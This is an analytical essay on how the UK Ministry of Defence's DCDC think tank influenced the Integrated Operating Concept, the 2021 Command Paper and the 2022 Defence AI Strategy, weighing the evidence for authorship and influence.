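# How the UK's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre influenced the Integrated Operating Concept and the 2022 Defence AI Strategy

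## What was DCDC, and what had it said about AI before 2020?

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC) was the UK Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank, based alongside the Defence Academy at Shrivenham, near Swindon. It published forecasts of the world several decades ahead, proposals for how British forces might fight in future, and guidance on how they should fight now. According to the ministry's *Defence Futures* page, the centre became a new organisation, Defence Futures, in July 2024, and another restructuring followed.

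The Ministry of Defence published the Integrated Operating Concept, its top-level statement of how Britain should use armed force, in September 2020 and a Defence AI Strategy in June 2022. DCDC had written about many of the same subjects before either appeared, but it is harder to establish whether that work shaped them.

The centre goes back to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, the Blair government's reassessment of the armed forces. By the UK Ministry of Defence's account, the review called for a dedicated function to think about the forces' future role. The ministry first called the body the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre. The first edition of its best-known series, *Global Strategic Trends*, followed in 2003. The centre became DCDC in April 2006, according to Powerbase's *Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre*, a wiki entry that quotes the ministry. By then it had taken on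 extra staff to reflect the needs of the individual services and had become the authority within defence for doctrine, concepts and futures work.

A two-star officer (a rear admiral, major general or air vice-marshal) ran DCDC. It sat under Joint Forces Command, which became Strategic Command in December 2019, but the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, the deputy to Britain's most senior officer, set its priorities. The cover of the UK Ministry of Defence's short pamphlet *Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre* (2016) carries the words "The MOD's independent think tank", a slightly odd label for a body whose priorities were set by a senior officer. Its independence was roughly limited to the freedom to print views that the government had not adopted. Its stated mission was to "inform Defence strategy, capability development and operational activity".

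DCDC produced foresight, concepts and doctrine. Its foresight work, chiefly *Global Strategic Trends*, describes long-term trends and possible futures. Concepts propose how forces should operate in future, to guide planners in designing forces and buying equipment. Doctrine is agreed guidance for existing forces.

### How a concept became official

The service chiefs backed DCDC's concepts. The clearest example is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Force Concept* (2017), or Joint Concept Note 1/17 (JCN 1/17). For this note, DCDC drew on operational lessons, on training and experiments run by NATO, allies and the three services, and on the views of academics and companies. DCDC's director issued it "as directed by the Chiefs of Staff", the professional heads of the armed forces. The foreword was in the names of the Vice Chief, the heads of the navy, army and air force, and the commander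 of Joint Forces Command.

JCN 1/17 replaced separate concepts for each environment, including the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Land Operating Concept* (2012), with a single joint one. The chiefs called it the principal guidance for all future force development. Its core was nine questions that defence "should not ignore", such as how to generate mass and how to get new capabilities into service quickly. These questions then prompted further papers. The foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JCN 2/17* (2017), a note on command and control, opens by quoting one of the nine, describes it as a challenge "identified and agreed by the Chiefs", and sets out to answer it. The influence of one DCDC concept on the next is therefore easy to document.

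Ministers and the ministry's head office set policy, deciding what Britain will buy, do and refuse to do. A concept is an argument addressed to them, among others, and is not itself policy. DCDC wrote that JCN 1/17 looked "beyond current policy and resource horizons". On its *Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD)* page, the UK Ministry of Defence similarly describes the task of the successor body's concepts branch as developing and assuring concepts that "inform and influence" policy, force design and capability development.

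The wording about the Chiefs of Staff does not distinguish concepts from doctrine either, since it also appears in a doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Theatre Entry* (2017). It means the military has approved issuing the document, not that the government is committed to the contents.

DCDC's forecasts had even weaker official backing. The centre printed a disclaimer in them saying that the findings were its own view and did not represent official policy. The Chief of the Defence Staff and the ministry's top civil servant still signed the foreword to the 2018 edition of *Global Strategic Trends* and recommended it to readers, which they could do without endorsing its conclusions.

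### What the forecasters expected of machines

The fifth edition of *Global Strategic Trends* (2014) was the basis for the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environment 2035* (2015), which narrowed the focus from the whole world to the conditions British forces might face in twenty years. DCDC then used both forecasts as context for its concepts.

In *Future Operating Environment 2035*, DCDC wrote mostly about "remote and automated systems", which it expected to be numerous. It predicted that armed versions would spread to developing states and non-state groups as prices fell. Swarms, in which many devices act together, would almost certainly become possible and might cancel the advantage of expensive equipment. DCDC expected some machines to be costly and multi-role, imitating and perhaps replacing crewed ones, and others to be cheap and specialised for one or two missions. It thought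 the cheap ones might adapt faster.

DCDC also expected law and ethics to constrain the use of these systems more than the technology would. It thought Western militaries would probably insist that people continue to decide whether to engage a target, while some adversaries would not. It recommended making investment in emerging technologies, "especially automated systems", one of defence's immediate priorities, alongside better understanding of the world and protection of the UK mainland.

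Three years later, DCDC gave AI its own heading in the sixth edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*. *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018), a government blog post, gives the publication date as 15 October 2018. Work had started in early 2016. DCDC's futures team reviewed the earlier editions, searched the literature, ran an online survey that drew replies from five continents, and held a workshop that chose 39 research topics. The team later added three more. It commissioned over 70 pieces of academic research from 42 institutions. Officers from Australia, Germany, Finland and Sweden worked in the team throughout, and a separate DCDC team challenged the logic and evidence. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, helped to build four alternative "future worlds", because readers had complained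 that identifying trends made the future look too smooth. DCDC declined to attach probabilities to its findings because it thought they would probably mislead.

From this, DCDC identified 16 "focus areas" where it saw potential for profound change, including "harnessing artificial intelligence". It recommended that governments join the public debate on AI early to build trust. It also recommended that Britain develop a technical, legal and ethical framework for AI with its partners and allies, and that it understand what AI can do, since failing to do so would give competitors an advantage. DCDC added that good data management would be vital to all of this.

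Under a separate heading on automation, DCDC expected machines to take over many combat functions and wrote that policy, rather than technology, would settle whether a human must stay in the loop for lethal force. This was a small change from 2015, when DCDC predicted that Western forces would keep a person in the decision rather than treating the matter as a choice still to be made.

### The 2018 concept on human-machine teaming

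DCDC's main statement on AI before 2020 was the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), or JCN 1/18, which came out in May, five months before that forecast. DCDC named the 2014 edition of *Global Strategic Trends* and *Future Operating Environment 2035* as the note's context, rather than the later forecast. It also described the note as "subordinate to" JCN 1/17, which had already said that "man-machine teaming will become increasingly important" and warned about the moral and legal step from machines that support decisions to machines that make them.

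In their shared foreword, the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser and DCDC's director described a race with adversaries to find the right blend of people and machines, and asked for a clear public debate on how far the country was prepared to trust machines. The adviser's involvement gave the concept a sponsor outside DCDC from the start. Its stated purpose also went beyond the military, since it was meant both to guide force development and to "help frame Defence strategy and policy on automation and autonomy".

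DCDC twice cited the ministry's position that Britain did not operate lethal autonomous systems and did not plan to develop them. It proposed no change to that policy.

DCDC limited JCN 1/18 to the period up to 2035 and to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. It left out artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do everything a human brain can do, and do it equally well. If the era of such machines approaches, DCDC wrote, the note's assumptions and deductions "will no longer be valid". That could happen before 2035, so anyone using the note as a guide to that year should first check whether its assumptions still hold.

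DCDC expected AI and robotics to develop exponentially, and so refused to give a timetable. It offered three overlapping phases instead.

- **Augment.** Machines give modest help to existing forces, mainly in surveillance, cyber operations and data processing. People still control most platforms remotely, and force structures need amending rather than replacing.
- **Parallel.** Machines work beside older equipment as its equals. They watch more ground for longer, and they collect so much data that software has to sort it.
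- **Supersede.** Falling costs and maturing machines make some current equipment obsolete. This can happen directly, as when an uncrewed fighter reacts faster than any pilot. It can also happen indirectly: heavy armour becomes useless if swarms destroy the tankers that bring its fuel.

The historical support for this scheme is the battleship, which aircraft first augmented, then operated in parallel with, and finally superseded. Between the world wars, navies spent most of their money on battleships, improving strengths the ships already had. Displacement nearly tripled, the main guns doubled their range, and speed rose by half. Aircraft in 1914 were slow and lightly armed, useful mainly for scouting and directing ships' gunfire. By 1941 carrier aviation dominated naval war, with much of the progress in aircraft design and production coming from civilian industry.

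The story explains why DCDC thought a modest investment in an immature technology could beat a huge one in a mature technology, but it is weak evidence. It is a single case picked with hindsight, and many interwar inventions never displaced anything. The analogy is also awkward because the cheap aircraft flew from an expensive carrier, and by DCDC's own reasoning, very expensive platforms that exist in small numbers are the most likely to become liabilities. DCDC did not take the analogy that far, and concluded that forces would need both "the few and capable and the cheap and many".

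The economic argument has better support from recent events. DCDC cited an American general's account of an ally firing a $3 million Patriot missile at a $200 quadcopter. Cheap machines could take losses that no crewed force would accept, and enough of them could overwhelm defences. To benefit from them, though, Britain would need to replace equipment sooner and procure it much faster.

DCDC also considered how AI would change the conduct of battle, which was the most speculative part of its analysis. It reasoned that small networks of good sensors and software could pick off any force that concentrated, which would favour the defender at the tactical level. But the side that moved first could place its sensors undisturbed and learn what normal activity looked like, so that any later enemy movement would stand out. The advantage would then go to the side that attacked first in the campaign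 and defended in individual fights. DCDC called for experiments, wargames and live exercises to study these interactions, which seems right because the reasoning involves so many steps.

#### Skills, data and assurance

JCN 1/18 is enthusiastic about the technology, but it also discusses at length why the ministry might fail to use it. DCDC called a chronic skills shortage "the major strategic issue for all actors". Technology companies were buying whole start-ups to get their staff, at an average of $5–10 million per expert, and defence would struggle to compete. DCDC suggested a register of security-cleared British nationals with AI and robotics skills, and enough in-house knowledge for the ministry to be an intelligent customer.

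The ministry's data was another obstacle. Much of it was fragmented or locked in suppliers' proprietary systems, so a company hired to build a military AI tool might not be able to get the data needed to train and test it.

DCDC worried most about assurance, which means showing that a system will behave acceptably. Conventional defence systems are largely predictable because they respond to a given event in a set way. Many AI techniques are not predictable and cannot provide reasons for their decisions. They are also easy to fool. DCDC reproduced a well-known demonstration in which invisible changes to the pixels of a photograph led an image classifier to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. It concluded that the ministry's ability to assure AI would limit how far it could use it. It also warned that buying components from foreign suppliers would become riskier, and that Britain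 needed either its own industrial base or clear standards for checking what it bought.

#### The case for teams

Chapter 4, which DCDC called the heart of the concept, argues that a well-designed team of people and machines will beat machines alone. It begins with a 2005 chess tournament open to any combination of humans and computers. Two American amateurs running three computers won, beating grandmasters with strong machines because they had a better process for working with theirs. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a weak human with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone.

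By 2018 the tournament, held thirteen years earlier, was already weak evidence of how long people would keep adding to what a machine could do alone. According to a footnote in the same chapter, DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess to the very highest level in four hours.

The rest of the chapter makes a stronger argument, based on how machines fail rather than how well they play games. Software does well at tasks that can be codified with clear rules and measures. It does badly with ambiguity and with situations unlike its training data, and when a complex automated system fails, it tends to collapse rather than degrade gradually. Accidents with American air defences and Dstl's research pointed to the need to integrate people properly into the system. Leaving humans to fill the gaps left by automation would produce something cheap and fragile. DCDC's example of work that would stay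 human was an assault through a building, where a soldier must instantly judge whether someone with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked one up.

People have limits too. In trials in 2016, Dstl and the defence company QinetiQ found that an operator could handle four or five systems at once, provided none needed full attention. When one did, the operator neglected the others. In other trials, one person could control a swarm of 80 or more drones if the swarm was presented as a single system. DCDC therefore wanted operators to be able to adjust a system's autonomy, giving it more for routine, low-risk tasks and less where context mattered. It presented this as the AI-age version of mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. Humans would remain responsible for judging risk.

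DCDC recognised that an operator could hold that responsibility but have only the illusion of deciding, if software filtered the information so that only one choice looked rational. It asked for certification and "meaningful human accountability". It was wary of creating legal obligations before the technology was possible or understood, and wanted any such move examined carefully in case the rules proved unworkable or others could misuse them. Its example was Nevada, where legislators defined autonomous vehicles so broadly that they accidentally included cars with crash avoidance and anti-lock brakes, and had to repeal the law. DCDC even accepted that some highly automated weapons might one day comply with the law of armed conflict better than people do, and that a state might then find it hard to justify not using them.

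### What would count as influence

By 2020, DCDC had a body of published views on AI that later ministry documents could have drawn on, but a resemblance alone would not show that they did.

The best evidence that DCDC influenced a later document is that DCDC staff wrote it, though their superiors may have dictated the main points. An explicit citation, such as the 2022 AI policy's reference to JCN 1/18, proves that somebody knew of the earlier work and thought it worth mentioning, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Helping to draft a document can matter more than being cited in it, but is harder to trace, because documents seldom credit an officer who argued for a paragraph in a meeting.

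Officials have sometimes said that DCDC had influence. In January 2016 Lord Campbell of Pittenweem asked what conclusions the government had drawn from *Future Operating Environment 2035*. The defence minister Earl Howe replied, in an answer reproduced in UKPOL's *Lord Campbell of Pittenweem* (2016), that DCDC had circulated the document internally throughout the 2015 defence review and that the work had informed the review's decisions. The reviewers could therefore read the forecast months before the public could. But "informed" is vague, and the surviving part of the answer names no decision that would have gone differently without the document. Nor does access to a study prove that it was used. In 2010 the historian Hew Strachan had told MPs that the arguments of an earlier DCDC study, *The Future Character of Conflict*, were "nowhere evident" in that year's thinking on strategy.

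Similar ideas in an earlier document are the easiest evidence of influence to find but also the weakest, because two documents can resemble each other when both drew on a third. JCN 1/18 borrows heavily and credits its sources in footnotes. DCDC took the "combat cloud", a network through which forces share information and control of machines, from David Deptula, a retired American general. The battleship story comes from the strategist T. X. Hammes. Even teaming was in circulation before 2018. DCDC noted that the Pentagon's "third offset" strategy, a plan to regain a technological edge over rivals, referred to it extensively. A civil servant drafting policy in 2021 could have found any of these ideas in the American originals, or heard them from an ally or a contractor, without reading JCN 1/18.

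A similarity between two documents is stronger evidence of influence when the shared feature is unusual, such as an odd phrase, an arbitrary sequence or a copied mistake. If a later document mentioned concerns about AI skills, that would be almost no evidence of DCDC's influence, because DCDC itself had said that everyone faced the shortage.

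## How much of the Integrated Operating Concept was DCDC's, and did it shape the Integrated Review?

General Sir Nick Carter, then Chief of the Defence Staff, launched the Integrated Operating Concept in September 2020 with a speech at Policy Exchange, a London think tank. The Ministry of Defence published a short illustrated version, *Introducing the Integrated Operating Concept*, and replaced it in August 2021 with a fuller one, *Integrated Operating Concept*. The officer who ran DCDC's parent organisation has said that his people wrote the concept, but he has not said which of them. The concept plainly shaped the ministry's plan of March 2021, the Defence Command Paper. There is much less evidence that it shaped the Integrated Review, the government-wide policy behind that plan.

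### Operating and warfighting

The ministry started from the claim that Britain's rivals meant to win without fighting. Disinformation, cyberattacks, proxy forces and economic pressure could all weaken an opponent without provoking a military response. The main example was Crimea in 2014, where Russian soldiers in unmarked clothing helped take the territory while Moscow passed them off as local militia.

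Armed forces that stay at home preparing for a major war can do little about this, so the ministry split military activity in two. "Warfighting" means fighting a war in the ordinary sense, as a last resort. "Operating" covers what forces do all the time short of that. They protect the country by guarding against air, sea and cyber intrusions, keeping a nuclear-armed submarine on patrol and helping civil authorities in emergencies. They engage by staying abroad, training partners and keeping in contact with rivals. They also constrain, which is the aggressive part of operating and includes going into danger alongside a partner's troops or sailing warships through waters that another state claims.

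The ministry also added competition to the four requirements of the traditional model of deterrence (comprehension, credibility, capability and communication). Britain would deter large wars partly by contesting a rival's small moves before they became a fait accompli.

Force design also changed. Instead of building forces for war and adapting them for everything else, Britain would build them to operate and adapt them for war at varying notice. It would keep some forces that it had designed for war from the start.

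All of this depended on multi-domain integration, which means making forces at sea, on land, in the air, in space and in cyberspace work as one. "Joint" operations already brought the services together at the level where commanders run a campaign. The ministry wanted the same in individual engagements and in the development of equipment. Air Marshal Edward Stringer (2026) gives an example in a paper he wrote in August 2020, reproduced in *Thoughts on the future from the recent past…*. The air force's planned combat aircraft and the army's anti-aircraft missiles were both meant to control the air, so the two programmes should have been developed together. They had not been, although each was supposedly building a "system of systems".

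The Integrated Operating Concept presents AI mainly as a reason why existing forces would become easier to find and destroy. The ministry expected cloud computing, machine learning, AI and quantum computing to combine within a decade to allow "an entirely new way of warfare". Software would search the data from huge numbers of sensors so fast that forces could hardly hide anywhere on earth. Crewed platforms too expensive to replace would face swarms of munitions that coordinate with one another, perhaps after a cyberattack had weakened the defences.

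The future force would therefore be faster and harder to detect. It would mix crewed, uncrewed and autonomous machines, and share information through a "combat cloud". The ministry called equipment that suited this future "sunrise" and equipment that would become too vulnerable "sunset". Forces News' *UK Military Chief Launches Integrated Operating Concept* pointed out at the time that the ministry did not say which equipment was in each category.

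### Who wrote it

The 2021 edition looks like any other DCDC publication. Its title page gives the job title of the centre's director below the usual wording about the direction of the Chiefs of Staff. The foreword is in the names of six senior officers, including the Chief of the Defence Staff and the heads of the three services. The imprint credits DCDC with the design, which probably means the layout. None of this shows who developed the ideas. The 2020 edition has quotations from Carter instead of such a title page.

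Stringer's testimony is better evidence. From 2018 to 2021 he ran joint force development, a command that included DCDC, the Defence Academy, the Royal College of Defence Studies and a directorate for joint warfare. In June 2022 he told a parliamentary inquiry that it was "my organisation which wrote the integrated operating concept", along with a Future Operating Concept that the ministry has not released (House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, *Defence concepts and capabilities*, 2022).

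He did not say that DCDC wrote it, but he said he liked to assemble a "tiger team" of the best minds from around his organisation and give them a few weeks or months, and he mentioned a navy captain who had led one. DCDC's job within the command was to write concepts, so its staff very probably took part, though they may have been a minority in a mixed team.

Stringer's August 2020 paper suggests that the concept's AI passages came from him or someone close to him. He wrote it about six weeks before the launch, and its description of AI being used "to crunch shared data at speed" closely matches the concept's "crunched at speed by artificial intelligence". Both texts also refer to platforms that Britain cannot quickly replace, munitions that coordinate with each other, and sunset and sunrise. The concept's 2020 edition calls for a "Theory of Winning", a phrase he used repeatedly in front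 of the Lords. But by his account the ministry had tested and endorsed the concept over the year before his paper, so he may have been borrowing from a finished text.

Carter contributed to the concept as well as endorsing it. During the Integrated Review, he told MPs in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the strategic context was "dynamic, complex" and had become much more competitive. The concept's account of the strategic context begins by calling it "increasingly complex, dynamic and competitive". His launch speech, *General Sir Nick Carter launches the Integrated Operating Concept*, includes a passage about how "authoritarian rivals" see peace and war, which the chiefs reused almost word for word in their 2021 foreword. However, Carter's speechwriter could as easily have taken phrases from the concept team as the team from the speechwriter.

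So Carter championed the concept, Stringer's command wrote it, and DCDC issued the second edition. How they divided the drafting is unknown.

### The likeness to DCDC's earlier work

JCN 1/18, DCDC's 2018 note on human-machine teaming, had already covered some of the ideas in the Integrated Operating Concept. Both contain the combat cloud and the expectation that cheap swarms will threaten costly platforms. The concept did not mention human-machine teams until its 2021 edition, in which the chiefs recommend fighting with "a very different balance" of them.

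This is weak evidence. DCDC had credited the combat cloud to an American general, and Stringer, who had held a senior post in Washington, could have learned of it there. By August 2021, human-machine teaming had already appeared in the Command Paper, in a passage about the army.

Neither edition of the concept includes the features unique to JCN 1/18. Both omit its three phases and its story about battleships, and neither has anything like its long discussion of assurance, DCDC's main worry in 2018. The concept has only a general remark that the legal, ethical and moral framework needs updating. We therefore can't tell from the AI passages whether whoever drafted them had read JCN 1/18.

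DCDC has a slightly better claim to the idea of integration. The foreword to JCN 2/17, DCDC's note on command and control, had already grouped exploiting information with being "more integrated as a force" and more adaptable. These aims are close to the concept's themes, but most Western militaries wanted similar things in 2017.

After the launch, DCDC drew on the concept in its own work. In November 2020 the UK Ministry of Defence (2020) issued Joint Concept Note 1/20, on multi-domain integration, which it described as "founded on the Integrated Operating Concept 2025", the concept's original name. The note covers 2030 and beyond, and the ministry wanted a formal review within twelve months so that it could revise the note using findings from experiments.

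A small change in wording suggests that this work then fed back into the concept. The 2020 edition listed one of the five domains as "Cyber", though it used a longer name elsewhere. The note called the domain "cyber and electromagnetic", and the 2021 edition's list also used the longer name. The change may just be tidy editing, but keeping terms consistent was DCDC's job.

### The Integrated Review

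The government published the Integrated Review on 16 March 2021. John Bew, the Prime Minister's foreign affairs adviser, was its lead author, according to Policy Exchange's *The Integrated Review*.

Stringer told the Lords that when the review began, the ministry's head office did not really use his organisation, which was "rather marginal to the Integrated Review". The organisation wrote occasional papers for Carter, some of which reached Bew's team. Stringer may have exaggerated how marginal it was, since he was clearly frustrated with head office and joked that his evidence might come across as therapy. But he had just claimed the credit for the concept, and someone trying to inflate his own importance would be unlikely to add that the main review of the period had mostly ignored him.

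The review and the concept are both preoccupied with competition between states, but Policy Exchange offers another explanation for that. It had been writing about "strategic competition" for some years, including while Bew ran its Britain in the World project, before he joined the Prime Minister's staff in 2019. A think tank is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but Bew evidently did not need a DCDC paper to come across the idea. Carter also launched the concept at Policy Exchange, so it is hard to say who took the idea from whom.

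Stringer's August 2020 paper is a better test, because he submitted it to the review team and it contained specific proposals. He questioned whether Britain needed the E-7 Wedgetail radar aircraft, the Crowsnest airborne radar system or the Watchkeeper surveillance drone. He argued that the ministry might do without them if experiments showed that AI could assemble the same picture from many cheap sensors. He also wanted the main aircraft in the next combat air programme to be uncrewed, with a crewed version approved only if the technology proved too immature.

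Seven months later the ministry kept all three surveillance systems, including a fleet of three Wedgetails, and described the new combat aircraft as "optionally-crewed". It did retire older equipment, such as its Hercules transports and earliest Typhoon fighters. So decision-makers accepted the general case for retiring old equipment and investing in new, but not Stringer's list. In 2026 he noted that some of the programmes he had doubted had since been cancelled or were in trouble.

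### The Defence Command Paper

The concept's influence on the Command Paper, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence in a competitive age* (2021), is much easier to show, because the ministry stated it. In the foreword, the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, cited the concept for the view that war and peace are no longer two separate states. Chapter 3 presents the concept as the statement of how defence intends to adapt, and the extra £24 billion over four years as the resources "needed to deliver on it". Chapter 4 opens with the concept's implementation.

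Chapter 7 goes further, though it misprints the name as "Integrating Operating Concept". In it, the ministry listed what the concept required, including credible forces, integration and persistent engagement, and wrote that "these requirements have driven our future capability plans". Few official documents are this explicit about where their ideas came from, although governments tend to present decisions they made for financial reasons as consequences of a doctrine.

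The historian Hew Strachan (2021) agreed that the concept "underpinned" the Command Paper. As a witness in 2010, he had found no trace of an earlier DCDC study in the strategic thinking of the time.

DCDC appears only once in the seven chapters on threats, strategy, people and forces, beside the Defence Academy in a graphic of Strategic Command's parts. In the chapters on the strategic context and the future battlefield, where a forecast would be most useful, the ministry took its four main trends from the Integrated Review and did not mention *Global Strategic Trends*.

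Persistent engagement and multi-domain integration carried over most fully. The ministry put persistent engagement "at the heart" of its approach overseas, and promised to enlarge its attaché network by a third, spend more on bases and keep more ships and troops abroad. It also said multi-domain integration would drive experiments, force development and the choice of equipment.

*General Sir Patrick Sanders' Speech at the Air and Space Power Conference* claims that Strategic Command, which he led, "was set up to deliver" the concept's two key elements, integration and an advantage below the threshold of war. But the command took that name in December 2019, nine months before the concept was published. Sanders was either thinking of early drafts or giving the command this purpose in hindsight.

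The concept's influence is less clear on AI. The ministry described its future combat air system as a mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous platforms, a phrase from the concept, and gave it more than £2 billion over four years. But the Command Paper's page on AI, where the ministry promised a strategy and a new centre, does not refer to the concept. Its arguments for AI had been around for years: faster decisions, longer range, lower costs and keeping people out of danger.

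### How policy changed the concept

The ministry revised the concept five months after the Command Paper, and the second edition shows that policy shaped the concept in turn. "Strategic competition", the term that Policy Exchange identifies with the Integrated Review, replaced "persistent competition", and "rivals" replaced most uses of "adversaries". The ministry also replaced the quotations from Carter, who was still in post, with one from Wallace, and removed Stringer's "Theory of Winning".

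The August edition of the concept took some passages from the March Command Paper. One, lightly edited, says that persistent engagement would help the ministry to "pre-empt and manage crises before they escalate" and leave hostile states and groups fewer openings. Another is about being able to "reconfigure, surge and apply hard power when the threat demands it". The term "persistent engagement" had been in the 2020 edition, so it went from the concept into policy and then back into the concept with more detail.

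The ministry was also more careful about force in the revision. In 2020 it had written that constraining a rival "will involve the use of force", and a year later it changed "will" to "may". It expanded the passage on warfighting, adding a warning that war could require the full resources of the state.

The ministry also said more about AI. In 2020 the concept had mentioned it only as one of the technologies behind new weapons and a new way of warfare, and as the means of searching sensor data for forces trying to hide. The ministry now treated data "applied by artificial intelligence" as central to gaining an advantage from information. It also warned for the first time in the concept that AI, like long-range missiles and cyber weapons, could blur the line between conventional and nuclear conflict, which might tempt a state to strike first in a crisis.

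### Did it underrate conventional war?

Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Emerging Threats and Opportunities (The UK Integrated Operating Concept)* described the framing of Carter's launch speech as "hawkish". After February 2022, the more common complaint was the opposite, that Britain had prepared for subtle competition but Russia had started the largest war in Europe since 1945.

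Carter said in his speech that none of Britain's rivals could "afford to go to war as we define it". He also warned that miscalculation could lead to escalation, and insisted that forces must be able to fight. But his claim about what rivals would choose to do proved wrong within seventeen months, and it had supported the decision to design most forces for operating first.

In June 2022 Lord Anderson of Swansea suggested to Stringer that the review and the Command Paper had bet that technology could beat mass. Stringer, who had helped write the concept but not those two documents, replied that people drafting such papers describe what is changing rather than what stays the same. All of them had said that war remained violent. He quoted a ministry colleague, Angus Lapsley: "Moving to grey-zone ops doesn't mean you don't need big grey things." The grey zone is the area between peace and war.

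He also disputed what mass means. A battleship in the world wars carried 1,500 to 2,000 sailors, while today's far more powerful warships carry 200 to 600. He thought Ukraine was already doing on a small scale what the concept had described, by linking its weapons together, using commercial satellites and hitting targets at long range.

The technological forecast does look good. Stringer said in 2026 that his team had also been finishing a classified study in 2020 of what British forces should look like four years later. The study used a Russian invasion of Ukraine as its scenario, and the first problem it explored was swarms of cheap attack drones. Outsiders can't check this while the study is unpublished. If his account is accurate, the planners had foreseen a conventional war that their public concept treated as a last resort.

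His defence is weaker on numbers and timing. Lord Anderson asked about the danger of retiring old equipment before its replacement works. Stringer accepted there would be a gap, because the Treasury would not pay for both forces at once, and suggested sharing the risk with allies. He argued that Britain might have time to modernise its army, since NATO members near Russia were buying armour and Russia was losing it. That is reasonable, but it relies on allies having the mass that Britain lacks. The Command Paper had cut the army's trained full-time strength from 76,000 to 72,500.

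Stringer thought the Command Paper repeated the aspirations of the Integrated Review without making hard choices, and asked whether a force that meant to be present everywhere should be shrinking its transport fleet. The Lords committee reached a similar view in January 2023. Its chair wrote in Wavell Room's *From aspiration to reality* (2023) that neither document had given enough sense of priorities even when it was new. In *Government Review of key UK defence strategic documents*, the committee called for an update to reflect the war and the weaker economy. Stringer and the committee were criticising the policy rather than the concept, although the ministry had said that one drove the other.

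Knighton (2023), the air force's new chief, cited the concept in *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton DSEI Keynote 2023* but cautioned that people talked about integration "as though it were an end in itself".

DCDC's next concepts restored the emphasis on fighting. *2040 Vision* (Rowell and Fossey, 2024) listed six tasks for defence: fight, protect, adapt, endure, engage and constrain. Peter Rowell was DCDC's head of concepts, so this is the centre's own account. The list kept the three operating functions of 2020 but put fighting first and added endurance, which the war in Ukraine had shown to be in short supply.

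The UK Ministry of Defence had left the *Integrated Operating Concept* (2020) online in the meantime. An archived copy of its web page, dated 14 July 2022, records the "temporary removal" of only the accompanying video, which was back by late October. The ministry withdrew the concept itself on 12 June 2025, the same month as a new Strategic Defence Review. The only reason the page gives is that the concept was "no longer current".

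## What did the 2022 AI strategy and policy take from DCDC?

The Integrated Operating Concept was still current in June 2022, when the UK Ministry of Defence published two documents on AI. The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is a plan for getting AI into use across defence. A companion policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, covers how to do so lawfully and ethically.

The policy statement cites DCDC's 2018 concept, JCN 1/18, where it makes human-machine teaming the ministry's default approach to AI. This is the clearest sign of DCDC's influence on either document. Most of the other content has better-documented origins elsewhere, and on autonomous weapons the ministry moved away from a definition DCDC had published.

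### The four objectives

The strategy's first objective is to make defence "AI ready", by which the ministry meant training its leaders and staff, recruiting specialists, putting its data and computing in order, and changing policies that got in the way.

The second is to adopt AI "at pace and scale". Here the ministry used "AI Now" to mean mature techniques that it could apply quickly to jobs like maintenance, logistics and personnel management, and "AI Next" to mean research on more ambitious military systems.

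The third objective is to strengthen the British companies and universities that defence relies on for AI. The ministry offered them easier procurement and better access to its data, computing power and test facilities.

The fourth is to influence how the rest of the world develops AI, through international norms, export controls and measures to stop accidents from escalating. The ministry also promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks", and to keep nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI.

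Defence already had over 200 AI research and development programmes, so the strategy was largely meant to coordinate and speed up existing work. Each command and major organisation had six months to respond, and the ministry planned to refresh the strategy after two years.

### The link through the Integrated Operating Concept

The Defence AI Strategy does not mention DCDC, *Global Strategic Trends* or JCN 1/18 in its main text or 30 endnotes. Its executive summary cites the Integrated Operating Concept for the view that information and rapid technological change are transforming the character of warfare, but this claim is very general and comes after citations of the Integrated Review and the government's National AI Strategy. The concept had more effect on the strategy's vocabulary. The ministry wanted to turn an "industrial age Joint Force" into an "Information Age Integrated Force", wording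 that relies on the concept's distinction between joint and integrated.

By then the war in Ukraine had weakened another of the concept's ideas, that war and peace were no longer two separate states. Ben Wallace had cited the concept for this view in 2021, but in his foreword to the AI strategy he wrote that Russia's invasion "removes any blurring of the line between war and peace". He added that years of malign activity had come before the invasion.

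Endnote 22 contains a more substantial link to the Integrated Operating Concept. The UK Ministry of Defence planned to direct AI Next research at five "capability challenges", military problems that it expected to last. It wrote in the endnote that these challenges came from its 2020 science strategy and reflected how defence needed to adapt in line with the concept.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Science and Technology Strategy 2020* (2020) bears this out. The five challenges are:

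- surveillance and reconnaissance in every domain;
- command and communications that link the domains;
- gaining an advantage below the threshold of war;
- new kinds of hard power, and protection against an enemy's;
- freedom to move and operate when an enemy is disrupting the electromagnetic spectrum.

The ministry wrote that it had identified these "in the context of" the Integrated Operating Concept, and that they "draw on, contribute to and support" its intent. It also named the Future Force Concept as context, which is the title of JCN 1/17, DCDC's 2017 note. So the AI strategy has an indirect link to an undisputed DCDC document, but the endnote doesn't mention the Future Force Concept, and a reader would have to follow the endnote to its source to find the link.

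The five challenges affected spending. The ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser committed to investing at least 1.2% of the defence budget in science and technology, and to moving the research portfolio towards the challenges within five years. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Capability Framework* (2022), published a month after the AI strategy, lists the same five challenges.

The concepts' effect on the list is harder to judge. The science strategy is dated 19 October 2020, less than three weeks after the Integrated Operating Concept came out. Its writers had probably seen drafts, and "contribute to" suggests that the strategy and the concepts influenced each other. Most armed forces would want better surveillance and communications even without such a concept. The challenge about competing below the threshold of war seems the most likely to have come from the Integrated Operating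 Concept.

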